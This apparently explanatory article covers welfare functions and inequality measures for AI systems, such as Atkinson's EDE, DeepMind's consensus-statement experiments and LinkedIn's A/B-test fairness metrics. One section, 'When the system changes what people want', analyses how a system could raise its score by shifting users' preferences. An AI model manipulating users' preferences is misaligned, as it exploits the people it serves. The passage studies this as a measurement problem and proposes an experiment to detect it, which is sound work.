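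Asheim and Zuber's own rule escapes both unwelcome conclusions. They sort people from worst-off to best-off and multiply each person's term by a further factor β, between 0 and 1:

β[*g*(*u*₍₁₎) − *g*(*c*)] + β²[*g*(*u*₍₂₎) − *g*(*c*)] + … + βⁿ[*g*(*u*₍ₙ₎) − *g*(*c*)]

Because the powers of β shrink so quickly, even an unlimited number of people at a given level can add only a limited amount. But the rule loses replication invariance, because copying a population moves weight toward its worst-off members. Suppose a developer chooses β so that the worse-off half of 100 million users has 75% of the weight. If the number of users grows to 1.2 billion, the worse-off half gets 99.9998%. The rule is then close to maximin, even though the developer hasn't changed β. The rule also makes the existence and well-being of unaffected people, such as Euclid, matter again.

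The table applies each rule to one person from each group. Every rule except the total uses ε = 1. In the last row, the developer counts all three groups throughout, and anyone who doesn't use the system saves 1 hour by other means.

| Rule | Model A at the start | 4-hour half leaves | Third group joins at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDE of current users | 8 | 16 | 7.3 |
| Total hours | 20 | 16 | 26 |
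| Critical-level sum, *c* = 3 | 1.96 | 1.67 | 2.65 |
| Critical-level sum, *c* = 5 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Rank-discounted sum, *c* = 3, β = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| EDE of a fixed population | 4 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

The rank-discounted sum rises with the departure and falls when the newcomers join, just as the EDE of current users does. With β = 0.9 it would do neither, but avoiding both effects in groups of a million people would require a β within about one ten-millionth of 1.

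### Counting people who don't use the system

Philosophers designed these rules for decisions about who will ever exist, but a person who cancels a subscription still exists. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the critical level is 2 and two people have lifetime well-being of 4 and 1. Subtracting the critical level from each person's well-being and adding the results gives 1. Cutting the second person's life short, so that their well-being is 0, would lower this sum to 0, which is bad. If the second person had never existed, the sum would be 2, so creating them at 1 would also be bad. Once someone exists, their well-being counts in full, even below the critical level. By that reasoning, a developer should count potential users whether or not they use the system.

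Blackorby and colleagues also warn against applying these rules to a single period. Maximizing the average well-being of the people alive in one year would mean painlessly killing anyone below the average, as long as nobody else was affected. They count lifetime well-being instead, so that an early death lowers a person's figure rather than removing it. Similarly, a developer can add up each starting user's benefits over a year, including those of users who leave. If A's 4-hour users leave after six months and save nothing afterwards, each one's total is 24 hours instead of 48. At ε = 1, the yearly EDE then falls from 96 to 68 hours, while the monthly EDE of current users doubles.

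That method covers people who leave but not those who never joined. To include the second group, the developer needs a fixed reference population, such as every adult in the countries where the system is available. LinkedIn's site-wide correction is only a partial solution because it includes members outside an experiment but leaves out non-members.

Under the separability axiom, adding non-users whom neither model affects doesn't change how two models rank. The reference population matters when models differ in whom they attract or drive away. Including non-users also requires a measure of benefit that applies to them. If the measure is hours saved by the chatbot, every non-user has zero, and at ε = 1 or above the EDE is zero until all of them join. Counting the hours people save by any means avoids this, but the developer then has to find out what non-users do instead.

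Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, show how much a developer can miss by studying only users. They cite a survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. In their own survey of 230 people, those who rarely or never used chatbots were more than four times as likely as regular users to name physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to name caregiving. Women were 30% less likely than men to be regular users, and rural residents 40% less likely than urban ones. They recruited respondents through an online research platform, so the survey probably missed people least comfortable with technology.

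Training on a fixed population gives non-users the largest weights. When the three groups save 16, 4 and 1 hours, their weights at ε = 1 are 0.08, 0.33 and 1.33. But non-users have no conversations to learn from, so multiplying their data by 1.33 achieves nothing. Hiring annotators may not supply this data, since only 5% of US online crowdworkers have never used a chatbot, according to Zhou and colleagues. A developer would have to recruit non-users deliberately and ask what they need. In interviews with 23 non-users, many wanted to use chatbots but had trouble learning how.

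Others choose not to use the system, and the EDE shouldn't give a developer a reason to pressure them. If someone gets as much from writing their own letters as they would from the chatbot, the developer should list that benefit for them, so that signing them up adds nothing to the EDE. The EDE formula doesn't specify whether to include people who never use the system but are affected by it, such as a landlord who receives letters that tenants wrote with its help, so the developer has to decide.

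### Counting conversations or comparisons instead of people

Even when the population is fixed, the developer's data may count some people several times. If group *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of whatever the developer counts, and each member has benefit *u*ₖ, the weight on a small gain across the group is proportional to

*p*ₖ / *u*ₖ^ε

The table shows model A at ε = 1. Model B gives everyone 9, so its EDE is 9 in every row.

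| Unit counted | Share from the 16-hour half | EDE of A | Weight of the 4-hour half relative to the 16-hour half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| Conversation, if 16-hour users have four times as many | 80% | 12.1 | 1 |
| Conversation, if 4-hour users have four times as many | 20% | 5.3 | 16 |
| Language group, if 4-hour users speak three languages and the rest one | 25% | 5.7 | 12 |
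| Comparison, if 16-hour users supply 90% | 90% | 13.9 | 0.44 |

In the second row, people use the system in proportion to what they get from it, which seems plausible for many products. The *p* in the formula is then proportional to *u*, and the weight becomes *u*^(1−ε). Counting conversations therefore lowers the effective inequality aversion from ε to ε − 1. A developer who chose ε = 1 would weight a small gain to either half equally, as the plain average over people does. When the better-off half supplies 90% of the comparisons, it gets more weight than the other half, even with ε = 1.

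Counting groups can raise or lower the result, depending on where someone draws the boundaries. Weighting groups by size, as Cousins does, helps, but the developer then needs to know how many people are in each group, not just how many of their conversations are in the data. For conversations and comparisons, the simplest remedy is to average each person's values and compute the EDE from those averages. This requires a record of which conversations belong to the same person, and it still gives no weight to someone who has left.

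### When the system changes what people want

Sometimes the same people stay and the system changes their preferences. Suppose a developer asks users how many saved hours the chatbot's help is worth to them each month. At first they like writing their own letters, and they value explanations of how to do it. If the chatbot always supplies finished letters instead, after a year they may come to prefer those. The table shows what each kind of help is worth to them:

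| Kind of help | By their old preferences | By their new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 9 | 4 |
| Finished letters | 4 | 12 |

Users who get explanations keep their old preferences and report a benefit of 9 hours, while users who get finished letters acquire the new preferences and report 12. A developer who trains on these reports will therefore get a system that supplies finished letters. Compared with explanations, finished letters are a loss of 5 hours by the old preferences and a gain of 8 by the new ones. Calculating the EDE requires one benefit for each person, but here each person has two, one under each set of preferences.

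Fixing the reference population doesn't help, because the list contains the same people before and after. Changing someone's preferences can affect the result in the same way as replacing a user who is hard to please with one who is easy to please. When ε is positive, the incentive to do this is stronger for people who have little. If a system persuades A's 4-hour users to value the same help at 9 hours, the EDE at ε = 1 rises from 8 to 12. Persuading the 16-hour users to value theirs at 21 hours raises it only to 9.2.

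Judging by the old preferences removes the incentive to manipulate people, but it also treats ordinary learning as worthless. If someone discovers through a chatbot that they enjoy statistics, their enjoyment would not count. Judging by the new preferences gives full credit for both learning and manipulation.

A developer could treat a person's earlier and later selves as two people and apply the welfare function to both. At ε = 1, finished letters score higher than explanations, 48 to 36. This assumes that an hour means the same to both selves, so the problem of interpersonal comparability arises even within one person. A more cautious rule allows a change only if it is better by both sets of preferences. This rule would block a system that leaves people worse off by both sets, but it does not rank explanations against finished letters.

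The developer could also measure something that doesn't depend on what people currently want, such as Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, or whether people can still write a letter unaided. But the developer would then be deciding on people's behalf that an ability matters, even for people who no longer want to use it.

An experiment can at least show whether a system has such an effect. The developer randomly assigns new users to receive either explanations or finished letters for a few months, then asks everyone, including those who have stopped using the system, to rate the same set of answers. If the two groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the system has changed how people judge its answers. The ratings alone won't show whether it changed their preferences or taught them to recognise a better letter.

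## What happened when welfare functions were tried

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested whether the choice of ε changes what people get from a system. Their system reads a small group's opinions on a political question and writes a statement that the whole group might endorse. It chooses between possible statements using a formula identical to Atkinson's EDE.

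### DeepMind's consensus statements

Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 questions by hand, such as whether the UK should ban short-haul domestic flights, and used a language model to expand them into a set of 2,922. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in 746 groups. Each person wrote a short opinion, then rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The system consists of two models, both built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. One writes statements, and had extra training on statements that participants rated as well written. The other is a reward model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a statement, and predicts how much that person would agree. For each question, the system follows these steps:

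1. Write 16 candidate statements based on the group's opinions.
2. Score every candidate once for each opinion.
3. Combine each candidate's scores into an EDE at the chosen ε.
4. Show the group the candidate with the highest EDE.

Because ε is used only in the third step, a developer can change it without retraining anything. While collecting training data, Bakker and colleagues drew ε at random from a log-normal distribution so that the models would learn from statements chosen under many degrees of inequality aversion.

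With ε = 0, groups in one comparison preferred the system's statements about 80% of the time to those of a Chinchilla model given only instructions or examples. The selection step contributed a smaller part of this. The full system won roughly 59% of the time against the same writing model without selection. On questions that divided a group, the full system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of rounds, compared with 32% without selection. The statements also depended on whose opinions the system received. When the researchers left out some people's opinions without saying so, those people's agreement was about half a point lower than the others'.

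### The null result

Bakker and colleagues then compared statements chosen at ε = 0, at ε = 1 and by maximin. They calculated all three kinds of welfare from each group's actual ratings. If the selection step worked, the statements chosen at ε = 0 should have the highest average rating, those chosen at ε = 1 the highest product of ratings, and those chosen by maximin the highest minimum rating.

None of the three showed the expected advantage. Only one difference was too large to attribute to chance, and it was in the opposite direction. Statements chosen for their average score pleased their least satisfied reader more than statements chosen specifically to please that reader did.

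Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already helps the person who agrees least, so the three rules give similar results. In one of their published examples, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. They rated a statement from the full system 5, 7, 3 and 7, and a statement from the version without selection 4, 6, 2 and 4. All four rated the first statement higher, so it scores higher at every ε. The rules can disagree only when a group has to choose between pleasing different members, and on about half the questions in the main test everyone started on the same side.

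That explains the small differences, but not why maximin did worse at its own task. The reward model's scores are a more likely cause. Bakker and colleagues assumed that the scores were cardinal and comparable between people, but they trained the model only to predict which of two statements the same person would rate higher. They dropped pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less and treated all the others alike, so a gap of two points counted the same as a gap of six. And since each comparison involved only one person's opinion, training didn't fix the zero point of one person's scores relative to another's.

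This matters much more for maximin than for the average. As the running example showed, adding a constant to one person's scores can change which option has the highest minimum, but never which has the highest average. Maximin also relies on the lowest of four or five imperfect predictions, while averaging all of them reduces the effect of any one error. Either problem could make maximin worse than the average at finding the statement with the highest minimum.

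The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. Testing involved 1,687 people, and the other evaluations account for 1,396 of them, so this one is unlikely to have had more than 291. Choosing the best of 16 statements beats no selection only 59% of the time, so the difference between two ways of choosing from the same 16 is probably even smaller.

The null result is therefore weak evidence about ε. It is better evidence that a developer can't put scores from a reward model trained on comparisons into Atkinson's formula and expect it to work as intended. A fairer test would use benefits measured from the same zero and in the same unit for everyone, and questions where the statement that is best on average differs clearly from the one that is best for the worst-off.

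### Ranked votes in the Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next version of the system, the Habermas Machine, replaced the welfare function with a simulated election (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It still writes candidate statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them, but it then turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking and uses the rankings as votes.

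*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* names the Schulze method as the voting rule. For each pair of statements, this method counts how many people prefer one to the other. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of majorities, judging each chain by its weakest majority. Near-copies of a statement don't split the vote. The article also explains the move away from welfare functions. It calls weighing the strength of one person's preference directly against another's "questionable", and warns that people could gain influence by exaggerating.

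Rankings avoid the problem with maximin above, because adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change that person's ranking. But rankings don't record how much each person gains or loses, so ε can't be applied to them.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 participants. In one experiment, 75 groups each compared its statements with those of a member who had been trained as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but even after adjusting for length, the researchers found that people endorsed them more strongly. The human mediators were members of the public with brief training. The experiment didn't include a version that used an EDE, so it doesn't show whether ranked votes work better than welfare functions.

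A different part of the procedure seems to have helped minorities. After the first vote, participants criticized the winning statement in writing, and the machine revised it. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views more weight than that. A developer who wants to protect dissenters may do better to ask them what is wrong with an answer than to adjust the welfare function's exponent.

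### Groups, games and two-party scores

Other researchers have kept numerical rewards but combined them differently. MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, trains a language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. Rawat lists it among the methods that make the rule for combining preferences explicit, along with Nash learning and maximal lotteries.

*APPA*, the method that shifts weight toward groups with low rewards, came two years later. It scores equality from 0 to 1, where 1 means all groups have identical rewards. Once the score reaches 0.99, *APPA* goes back to a plain average. On one task, the score was at least 0.999 at the end of training, so the groups' rewards had converged, though possibly at a low level.

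*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests AI models on two-player games and compares their choices with the best outcome by total payoff, by Nash welfare and by maximin. The three rules largely agree, so the main results use only the total. The exception is Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. For example, if both players give way, each might get 3, and if only one does, that player might get 2 and the other 4. Both outcomes total 6, but Nash welfare and maximin favour the equal one. As with the consensus statements, a test can detect the effect of ε only if it includes choices like this one.

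*GTAlign*'s joint score is the geometric mean of one user's welfare and the model's own, so it doesn't measure how benefits differ between users. Half of the user's welfare is answer quality, and the rest rewards short answers and brief reasoning. The model's welfare is 40% answer quality, 20% response length and 40% how well the model follows and carries out a prescribed style of game-theoretic reasoning.

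The results are still instructive, because *GTAlign* trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on both the geometric mean and an equally weighted sum:

| Test set | User and model welfare, trained on the sum | User and model welfare, trained on the geometric mean | Average of the two (sum, then geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0.29 and 0.63 | 0.42 and 0.61 | 0.46, then 0.51 |
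| Writing requests | 0.40 and 0.78 | 0.47 and 0.75 | 0.59, then 0.61 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 and 0.80 | 0.66 and 0.82 | 0.71, then 0.74 |
| Safe and harmful requests | 0.62 and 0.80 | 0.62 and 0.82 | 0.71, then 0.72 |

On the first two test sets, the geometric mean raised the lower figure and slightly lowered the higher one, as inequality aversion should. But it also raised the average on all four sets. A model trained perfectly on the sum would have the highest sum, so at least part of the improvement must come from the geometric mean being easier to learn from. These figures should therefore not be read as the result of a different judgment about fairness.

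In a small user study, average satisfaction was 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for a model that had only learned from examples. The study didn't include the model trained on the sum, so it doesn't show which way of combining the two scores people prefer.

### Deciding whose feedback to collect

The most direct recent test of ε concerns an earlier stage of training. Human feedback is expensive, so developers often use an AI model to predict most people's preferences and pay for human answers to only some of the questions. If the predictions are worse for some people than for others, the developer has to decide whose answers to spend more on. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function to make that decision.

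They measure how well the training data represent each person on a scale where 1 means without error. The measure is 1 minus the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a choice and the choice the person actually makes. Buying a human answer removes the error on that question. The method estimates the errors with three other AI models, then repeatedly buys the answer that adds most to

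*w*₁*f*(*U*₁ + 0.5) + … + *w*ₙ*f*(*U*ₙ + 0.5)

where *U* is how well the data represent a person, *f* is Atkinson's function and *w* is a weight that can favour a chosen group. Buying one answer at a time might seem short-sighted, but Ding and colleagues prove that it gives the best possible total for the estimated errors. This works because each answer affects only one person's *U*, and each further gain to that person counts for less.

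One experiment compared ε = 0, which weights everyone equally, with ε = 6, which gives more weight to people who are worse off. It used fictional people with written profiles and synthetic preferences, and the budget covered answers to 20% of the questions. With equal weights, the method represented the worst-represented tenth of people about 5 to 6 percentage points better than choosing questions at random. Raising ε to 6 added another 0.08 to 0.29 points. Most of the benefit came from finding the questions on which the AI's guesses were wrong.

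Although an ε of 6 is far above anything in the surveys of attitudes to income, it had such a small effect because the people in these data were nearly equal to start with. In the collection based on Africa, *U* was 0.82 on average and 0.77 for the worst-represented tenth. With 0.5 added to both, an improvement for someone in the lower group counts 1.25 times as much as the same improvement for the average person, since (1.319/1.271)⁶ is about 1.25. The same ε would give a ratio of 4⁶, or 4,096, between model A's 4-hour and 16-hour users.

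The choice would have mattered more if Ding and colleagues had counted errors instead. The average error was 0.18 and the worst tenth's was 0.23. Minimising malfare at *q* = 7, which raises the errors to the same sixth power in the weights, would have given a ratio of about 4.1. The malfare example with two classifiers shows the same effect.

Inequality aversion had a clearer effect when the developer also favoured some people for other reasons. It limited how much this priority could harm everyone else. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a random tenth of the population, that group received over a third of the budget at ε = 0. Raising ε to 6 moved some of that money elsewhere, because the favoured people were soon well represented, and the worst-represented tenth gained 1.2 to 1.5 points.

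The choice of ε and weights had little effect on the trained models. Ding and colleagues trained language models on data collected under four combinations of ε and weights, then tested how well the models predicted the same people's preferences on new questions. In the two collections they examined, the combinations differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure, while using their method instead of buying answers at random improved the same measures by at least 0.37 points. Thirteen human raters also ranked answers from models trained with the method above those from models trained on randomly bought data. However, the raters judged how well each answer suited a fictional profile, so the benefit to real users remains untested.

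### LinkedIn's choice experiment

Companies have used inequality measures on a much larger scale to monitor live products. LinkedIn's *Fairness through Experimentation*, by Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, reports lessons from calculating the Atkinson index in thousands of A/B tests over more than a year.

To choose ε, LinkedIn asks decision-makers to imagine running a company that expects a million sessions a week, with 95% of them from the more active half of its users. Engineers can bring the split to 70/30, but the total will fall. The decision-maker gives the lowest total they would accept. The answer makes the two situations equally good, so their EDEs must be equal:

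new total × (1 − index at 70/30) = 1,000,000 × (1 − index at 95/5)

The only unknown is ε. Solving the equation for three possible answers gives:

| Lowest acceptable total | Implied ε |
|---|---|
| 900,000 | 0.22 |
| 749,000 | 0.5 |
| 476,000 | 1 |

Someone with an ε of 1, the value the United Nations uses, would therefore give up more than half of the company's sessions. Few executives are likely to say they would, and mentioning 900,000 as a possible outcome encourages answers that imply a low ε. The question is also about sessions, which measure usage rather than benefit.

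LinkedIn treats a 0.01 increase in the index as equivalent to losing 1% of sessions. This is accurate only when there is almost no inequality. When the index is 0.50, the EDE is half the average, so a 0.01 increase lowers the EDE by 2%.

### Telling a real change from chance

Two groups of users will differ slightly in their index even if the feature does nothing. LinkedIn's solution uses the fact that the index depends on only two averages, *M*, the average of everyone's metric *x*, and *P*, the average of *x*^(1−ε):

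index = 1 − *P*^(1/(1−ε)) / *M*

In a large sample, both averages vary around their true values in a bell curve, and a small error in either changes the index almost in proportion. LinkedIn's formula for the resulting variance has three terms, one for the error in each average and one for the tendency of the two errors to go together. It simplifies if we first calculate a number *z* for each person:

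*z* = (EDE/*M*) × [*x*/*M* − (*x*/EDE)^(1−ε) / (1−ε)]

The variance of the index is then the variance of *z* across people, divided by the number of people. For model A at ε = 0.5, *z* is −0.96 for the users who save 16 hours and −0.84 for the others, so its standard deviation is 0.06. With a sample of 100 users, the index of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.006. To compare two versions of a product, LinkedIn adds the variances of their indices.

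Saint-Jacques and colleagues checked the variance formula by drawing repeated samples from real LinkedIn data, and the variance across samples was typically within 4% of the formula's result. In simulations with values of ε from 0.01 to 0.99, the formula was up to 5% off with 100 users and within about 1% with 10,000 or more. The calculation needs only sums of powers of each user's metric, which many computers can add up in parallel, so LinkedIn can run it for all its experiments at once.

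### People outside the test

Many tests include only some of a site's members, and a feature can make those members more equal while leaving the rest further behind. LinkedIn therefore estimates the index for the whole site as if everyone in the targeted segment had the feature. It scales up the sums of *x* and *x*^(1−ε) from the test to the size of the segment, adds the sums for all other members, and calculates the index from the totals. It does the same for the version without the feature and compares the two.

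Suppose half of a site's members have 1 session a week, a quarter have 9 and a quarter have 16. A test on the two more active groups raises the members with 9 sessions to 16 and changes nothing else. Among the members in the test, the index at ε = 0.5 falls from 0.02 to 0. Across the whole site, it rises from 0.25 to 0.265, because the least active half now has a smaller share of the sessions.

But nobody loses anything, and the site-wide EDE rises from 5.1 to 6.25 sessions. A reviewer who looks only at the index would flag a feature that raises welfare under every function in Atkinson's family. LinkedIn reports both the average and the index, so its reviewers can calculate the EDE, which would be a better figure for deciding whether to keep a feature.

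### What LinkedIn found

Every month, a team at LinkedIn reviews the experiments that most increased or reduced inequality and talks to the people who ran them. The most useful finding is that changes with no effect on average often did affect inequality, because some users gained while others lost. In one case, a team promoted a feature without any apparent harm to the rest of the site, but the index showed that engagement had become less equal. The team eventually cancelled the promotion.

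Changes that made the site faster or more reliable tended to reduce inequality, as did improvements to a version of the app for slow connections. Two changes to notifications also tended to reduce it: sending ones that helped new members get started, and combining those for very active members, who might otherwise get one for every reaction to a post. These two changes show the weakness of going by the index alone, since it improved both when people with little engagement gained some and when a change mainly affected people who already had a lot.

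In one experiment that LinkedIn describes in more detail, the company notified active job seekers within minutes of a suitable job being posted. Engagement rose and became more equal. It rose more for members with weaker professional networks, who were less likely to hear about jobs from people they knew. Applications also spread more evenly across job postings. LinkedIn multiplied its published effect sizes by a random number to keep the real ones confidential, so only their directions are informative.

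Some caution is needed with the general findings because a team that reviews only the largest of thousands of effects will pick out some that are large by chance. LinkedIn also doesn't give the number of experiments behind each pattern. Even so, the people who ran the experiments often hadn't intended the effects on inequality, and a company that looked only at averages would have missed them.

The index doesn't say which users gained or lost, so LinkedIn has to search for the groups involved. A formula in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 to the quality of each user's recommendations, can help:

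1 − index = (1 − index between groups) × (1 − index within groups)

If all of model A's 16-hour users have strong networks and all its 4-hour users have weak ones, the index is 0.10 between groups and 0 within them. If the strong-network and weak-network groups have the same mix of 16-hour and 4-hour users, the index is 0 between groups and 0.10 within them, and network strength explains none of the inequality.

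### Twitter's choice of metric

In 2022, Lazovich and colleagues at Twitter compared several economic measures of inequality that don't require knowing users' demographic groups. They found the share of engagement that goes to the top 1% of users particularly useful because engagement on Twitter is so concentrated. This measure is easy to explain, doesn't require choosing ε, and avoids the Atkinson index's problem with zeros, which matters when most people receive no engagement.

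The top 1% share has the opposite weakness. Under model A it is 1.6%. If the 4-hour users lost all their benefits, it would rise only to 2%, whereas the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 would rise from 0.10 to 0.50. The top share is useful for checking whether a few accounts on a platform get nearly all the attention, but it is a poor guide for a chatbot developer concerned about the users it serves worst.

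In a follow-up, *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) recommend inequality measures as a proxy for average disparities between demographic groups when a company can't measure those disparities directly. These measures are less reliable for the group that fares worst, especially if it is small. For example, if 99% of users save 10 hours and a minority of 1% saves none, the Gini index is only 0.01.
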